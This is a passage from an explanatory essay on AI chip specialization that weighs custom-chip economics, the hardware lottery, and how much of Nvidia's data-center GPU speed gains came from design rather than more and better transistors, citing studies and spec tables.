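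It is less clear that the slowdown in general-purpose chips explains the rise of custom ones. By October 2025, Amazon had installed nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for a single customer, the AI company Anthropic. That month, Anthropic also agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. With orders that large, a specialized chip could have paid off even when general-purpose chips were improving by 48 percent a year. At that rate, Thompson and Spanuth put the break-even point at a million chips for a specialized chip that is only twice as fast.

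A cloud company's alternative to a custom chip is also usually a GPU, and GPUs have been improving much faster than 8 percent a year. If they gained 40 percent a year, a twofold advantage over them would last only about two years. But a large buyer can save money by designing a chip that is no faster than a GPU. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 75 percent, so customers pay roughly four times what its products cost to make. Huawei has another advantage, since American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

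Chips for smaller markets would be a better test of the economic argument, because whether those designs pay depends on the slowdown. Outside AI, Google described a video-compression chip in 2021 that it found 20 to 33 times as cost-efficient for YouTube's work as well-tuned software on ordinary servers, but YouTube is a large customer too. Thompson and Spanuth expected many applications to go without specialized chips, either because their computations are irregular, as in databases, or because their users are too few or too scattered to pay for a design. Cloud companies can help scattered users by building a chip and renting it out, as Leiserson and colleagues also expected.

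### The case for keeping chips programmable

Specialization can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had the main methods for training neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the approach lost out at first because the computers of the time were poorly suited to it. As late as 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

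Hooker worried that chips built around matrix multiplication would make it more expensive to try anything else. Her example was the capsule network, an approach to image recognition whose operations run poorly on GPUs and TPUs. It's hard to know how much this holds back research, since nobody can tell which slow ideas would have succeeded on other hardware. But the mechanism is plausible, and it reinforces itself because researchers choose methods that run fast and chip designers then optimize for those methods.

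Designers can also misjudge what a domain will need. Jouppi and colleagues noted that most architects were building accelerators for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, even though these networks made up just 5 percent of Google's inference work in 2016. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. The TPU's matrix unit remained useful because transformers also consist largely of matrix multiplications, but a chip built more narrowly around the networks of 2016 might have become worthless.

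A computer architecture group at UCLA concludes that building separate accelerators that each handle a few workloads is economically inefficient and stunts innovation, even if each accelerator succeeds. Dally and colleagues prefer to add specialized instructions to a programmable chip. In their work on DNA comparison, programming an ordinary GPU took one day and made it 25 times as energy-efficient as a CPU. A reconfigurable chip was four times as efficient as the GPU but took two months, and a fully specialized chip was 16 times as efficient as the reconfigurable one. They estimate that a GPU with one added instruction for this kind of calculation would match the fully specialized chip. Nvidia added such instructions to its H100 in 2022 and advertised speed-ups of up to seven times over its previous GPU.

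This approach only partly answers Hooker. Someone still has to decide which instructions are worth adding, and a field with few customers may never get the ones it needs. Researchers in such a field can still use the GPU's ordinary lanes. By a rule of thumb from Stanford's parallel computing course, CS149 (2025), GPU cores do about ten times as much work per watt as a CPU running well-written code, provided the problem has enough parallelism and arithmetic to keep them busy.

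## How much of the gain in AI chips came from design

Leiserson and colleagues expected better design to replace shrinking transistors as the source of speed gains. AI chips are a way to test this, because they kept improving quickly after improvement in general-purpose chips had slowed. If they were right, design should explain more of the gain in AI chips than smaller transistors do.

### Nvidia's data-center GPUs since 2007

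Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Thompson, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also co-wrote this one. They fitted an exponential curve to each measure and calculated its doubling time. They used peak figures from the specifications rather than speeds measured on real programs, and counted tensor cores wherever a chip had them.

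| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) | 51% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), chips with few | 20% | 3.79 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (data fetched per second) | 23% | 3.4 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 |

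Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of 41 percent a year. FP16 speed grew much faster than that, but FP16 speed per dollar grew at the same rate. The price data are weak, since Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the chips. Among the fastest chips of each year, prices rose by 23 percent a year, and rated power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

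The gap between FP16 and FP64 is evidence of specialization. Both kinds of arithmetic run on the same chips, and better transistors should help both about equally, so most of the difference must come from how Nvidia used the space on the chip. Neural networks rarely need 64-bit numbers, which are used mainly in scientific simulation. Nvidia added tensor cores for 16-bit arithmetic in 2017, and its B300 of 2025 has very few 64-bit units. AMD's best GPU of 2025, by contrast, had 63 times the B300's FP64 peak and a slightly higher FP16 peak, according to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

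FP64 growth is an imperfect measure of the contribution from better transistors, so the growth beyond it doesn't exactly match the contribution from design. Nvidia made room for 16-bit arithmetic partly by cutting 64-bit units, so FP64 grew more slowly than the transistors allowed. But Nvidia also added tensor cores for FP64 in 2020, so FP64 growth includes some specialization. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, and the researchers used 32-bit speeds for those earlier chips. Part of the FP16 growth therefore comes only from the switch to shorter numbers.

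### Dividing a thousandfold gain

Nvidia's Bill Dally divided the credit more directly in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for a conference talk. He compared the K20X GPU of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100 of 2022, which could do 4,000 trillion. Of this thousandfold gain, he credited a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that each do more arithmetic, and only 2.5 to the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing. These factors multiply to 500. The remaining factor of two comes from sparsity, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four weights are zero.

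Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reported Dally's conclusion that shrinking transistors had little impact. This is Nvidia's own account, and it reflects well on the people who gave it. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, on Nvidia's blog, that Dally's research team of more than 300 helped deliver the gain.

Dally's factors multiply to the right total, but 2.5 looks far too low for manufacturing. The faster clock alone accounts for a factor of 2.5, since the K20X ran at 732 megahertz and the H100's tensor cores run at about 1,830. The H100 also has 80 billion transistors, 11 times as many as the K20X. In each clock cycle, it can do about 540,000 multiply-and-adds on 8-bit numbers, while the K20X could do 2,688 on 32-bit numbers. That 200-fold increase matches the product of Dally's factors for number formats and instructions. Shorter numbers let Nvidia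 fit more arithmetic units into a given area, but some of the increase must have come from the additional transistors.

The table shows how much the split changes if the extra transistors count as a manufacturing gain.

| | Dally's split | Extra transistors counted as manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 28 |
| Design, including number formats and sparsity | 400 | 36 |
| Total gain | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

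The second split is only a rough illustration. The H100 is 45 percent larger than the K20X, so not all of its extra transistors came from shrinking, and clock speed depends partly on design. The H100 also uses more power. Dally gives its rating as 700 watts, about three times that of the K20X. Still, once the extra transistors are included, design no longer accounts for much more of the gain than manufacturing.

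Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed an even larger gain, a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024. But he was comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, with sparsity included. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and sparsity doubles it again, so these changes account for a factor of eight. Without them, the gain was about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to the mixed comparison because the number of bits cannot keep falling, so it is no guide to future gains.

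### More transistors in every generation

Transistor counts are the strongest evidence against the view that most of the gain came from design. The table uses Nvidia's published figures, with peak speeds that exclude sparsity.

| GPU | Year | Process node | Silicon area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Peak per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
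| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 561 | 7.1 | 3.9 (32-bit) | 0.6 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 610 | 15.3 | 21 | 1.4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 815 | 21.1 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 826 | 54.2 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 814 | 80 | 990 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 5 nm class | about 1,600, in two dies | 208 | 2,250 | 10.8 |

The V100 introduced tensor cores, and peak 16-bit speed per transistor quadrupled in a year. The A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the V100, but it had 2.6 times the transistors. Speed per transistor rose sharply again with the H100, partly because of a faster clock, then fell slightly with the B200. So in two of the last three generations, the whole gain in 16-bit speed came from adding transistors. The table leaves out the A100's sparsity and the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, which are real design gains for networks that can use them.

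The B200 got most of its extra transistors without a new generation of manufacturing. A standard lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, according to Liang's *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025). Nvidia's largest chips have been close to that limit since the V100, so for the B200 Nvidia joined two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package with a fast link between them. Joining dies is an advance in fabrication, which the 2020 paper includes in the Bottom, but it doesn't depend on shrinking anything. It also doesn't make transistors much cheaper, since the customer pays for twice the silicon.

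Earlier data show the same reliance on transistors. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, examined 4,031 processors released since 2000 and found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially. The growth came from denser circuits and, in GPUs, also from larger dies. They considered the rise in clock speed, from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz, the biggest source of GPU improvement. They measured ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic before tensor cores had spread to most products, so they would have missed much of the gain from specialization for AI.

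### Correcting for better transistors

One way to isolate the effect of design is to estimate how much faster a chip should be given its transistors, and compare that with the actual improvement. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) does this with a model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses process node, chip size, clock speed and power limit to predict how much faster one chip should be than another. Fuchs and Wentzlaff divided the actual improvement by the predicted one and called the result the chip specialization return. A return of 1 means that better transistors, or more of them, explain the whole improvement.

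For chips that mine Bitcoin, speed per unit of area rose 510-fold in about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 for design. GPUs improved 13- to 16-fold in speed and energy efficiency at drawing video games, but design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. For the fastest video-decoding chips, the design factor was below 1, meaning that they improved less than their transistors should have allowed.

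These figures understate the benefit of specialization because they mostly compare specialized chips with earlier specialized chips. The first move away from general-purpose hardware had already brought a large gain. The best Bitcoin chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the original CPU, and improvements among the specialized chips accounted for only a factor of 600. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that moving to a new type of chip brings a one-time gain, after which progress depends mostly on transistors. They called the eventual limit the accelerator wall.

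Neural networks looked more promising. The return rose by a factor of up to six on reconfigurable chips running two image-recognition networks, as researchers found better ways to arrange the calculations. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this to level off as the field matured. They projected a further 2.1- to 3.4-fold gain in speed by the end of transistor scaling, which they assumed would come at 5 nanometres. Manufacturers have since reached 3 and 2 nanometres. The study also didn't cover tensor cores or compare generations of TPUs, so we can learn little from it about the most important AI chips.

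A second approach is to hold the transistors fixed and change the design. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, examines whether a new design made at 12 nanometres could match Nvidia's chips made at 7 and 5. It starts by estimating how much an unchanged design would gain from better transistors. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic hardware into the same area and runs it 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. But memory bandwidth depends on separate memory chips and stays constant in the model. For a workload typical of language models that takes 100 seconds at 12 nanometres, the estimate is as follows:

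| What limits the work | Seconds at 12 nm | Seconds at 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 64 | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 26 | 26 |
| Other delays | 10 | 3.9 |
| Total | 100 | 34 |

The overall gain is 2.9-fold, while three doublings would bring an eightfold gain. The arithmetic gets so fast that memory takes up three quarters of the remaining time. By the article's estimates, moving from 5 to 3 nanometres lowers the cost of a transistor by only about 4 percent.

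The researchers then modeled a 12-nanometre design called Galileo. It uses many simple in-order cores with wide arithmetic units, leaves out most 64-bit hardware, and sends data to the cores before they request it. This is close to what the 2020 paper calls hardware streamlining. One version had about the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 on a smaller die. In the simulations, it was 2.5 times as fast at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training because its arithmetic units spent less time idle.

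A larger version of Galileo was only 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training. It was slower at training one language model, BERT, for which the H100 could use 8-bit arithmetic. It was also already at the maximum die size, so its designers could not simply add more units. Nobody has built Galileo, and the simulation leaves out the problems that turn up in manufacturing or in other people's software. The comparison also used the specifications of a 350-watt H100, which peaks at 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for the 700-watt version. But even if the figures are too favorable to Galileo, they suggest that a good design can make up for about one generation of manufacturing, and perhaps two.

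### Whether the credit can be divided at all

These studies disagree partly because they classify the same gain differently. Suppose a designer uses twice as many transistors to build twice as many arithmetic units. Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit the transistors, since the underlying design is the same. Leiserson and colleagues count parallelism as part of hardware streamlining, so they could credit the design for using the transistors well. Dally's split seems to put much of this gain under instructions.

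The contributions also have no natural percentage shares, because they multiply. In the illustration above, manufacturing contributed a factor of 28 and design a factor of 36. Without the design changes, the H100 would be 28 times as fast as the K20X instead of 1,000 times, a loss of 97 percent of its speed. Without the manufacturing gains, it would lose 96 percent, so either could be credited with nearly all of the improvement. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each about half, but this is a convention for sharing credit, not a measure of what would have happened without one of them.

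Even multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) splits AI's energy efficiency into silicon, number formats, architecture and the wider system, but calls the split heuristic because the terms interact strongly. Tensor cores, for example, are worth the space on the chip because neural networks tolerate numbers with few bits, and they are useful only if memory can supply data fast enough.

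So the test shows that design contributed a lot, but it can't show that design contributed more than manufacturing did. Much of design's contribution came from putting new transistors to good use. The 2020 paper addresses what happens when chips stop gaining transistors, and AI chips are still gaining them.

### Few bits left, slow memory and rising power

Using shorter numbers has been one of the easiest ways to speed up AI chips, but there is little room left to shorten them. The chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving its length twice more would leave a single bit. Shorter numbers also make a network less accurate unless its developers compensate, which adds work. Liang estimates that 4-bit arithmetic could bring the gain since 2012 to 10,000-fold, but only where the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

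Memory is a more immediate problem. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth grew by 32.5 percent a year, or by a factor of about 160 over 18 years. The shortage of bandwidth that slowed the first TPU is therefore a growing problem for GPUs too. Nvidia eased the shortage in 2016 by switching to high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and places them beside the processor. This more than doubled the best bandwidth available on its data-center GPUs, but arithmetic speed soon outgrew bandwidth again.

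The H100 can do about 330 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to fetch all the model's weights for each new token (a word or part of a word) and does only about one operation per byte. It therefore runs at roughly 0.3 percent of its peak, and more tensor cores would not speed it up. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. But each user's working data also takes up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

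Power use is rising too. Liang found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose about 1,000-fold between 2012 and 2025, while their energy efficiency rose only about 100-fold. The rest of the speedup must have come from using more electricity per GPU, all of which turns into heat that the data center has to remove. Putting several dies in a package makes each GPU faster but does not by itself reduce the energy per operation.

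All this fits the 2020 paper's warning of diminishing returns. Nvidia's introduction of tensor cores in 2017 gave a large one-time boost. A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today argues that parallelism has limits too, because it depends on a growing supply of transistors and parallel chips eventually run into the same power limits as other chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs will keep improving at the rates they measured, because shorter numbers and multiple dies are short-term solutions. The best reason to expect further gains from design is that AI methods are still changing. AI researchers can change their calculations to suit the hardware, while Bitcoin miners have to perform one fixed calculation.
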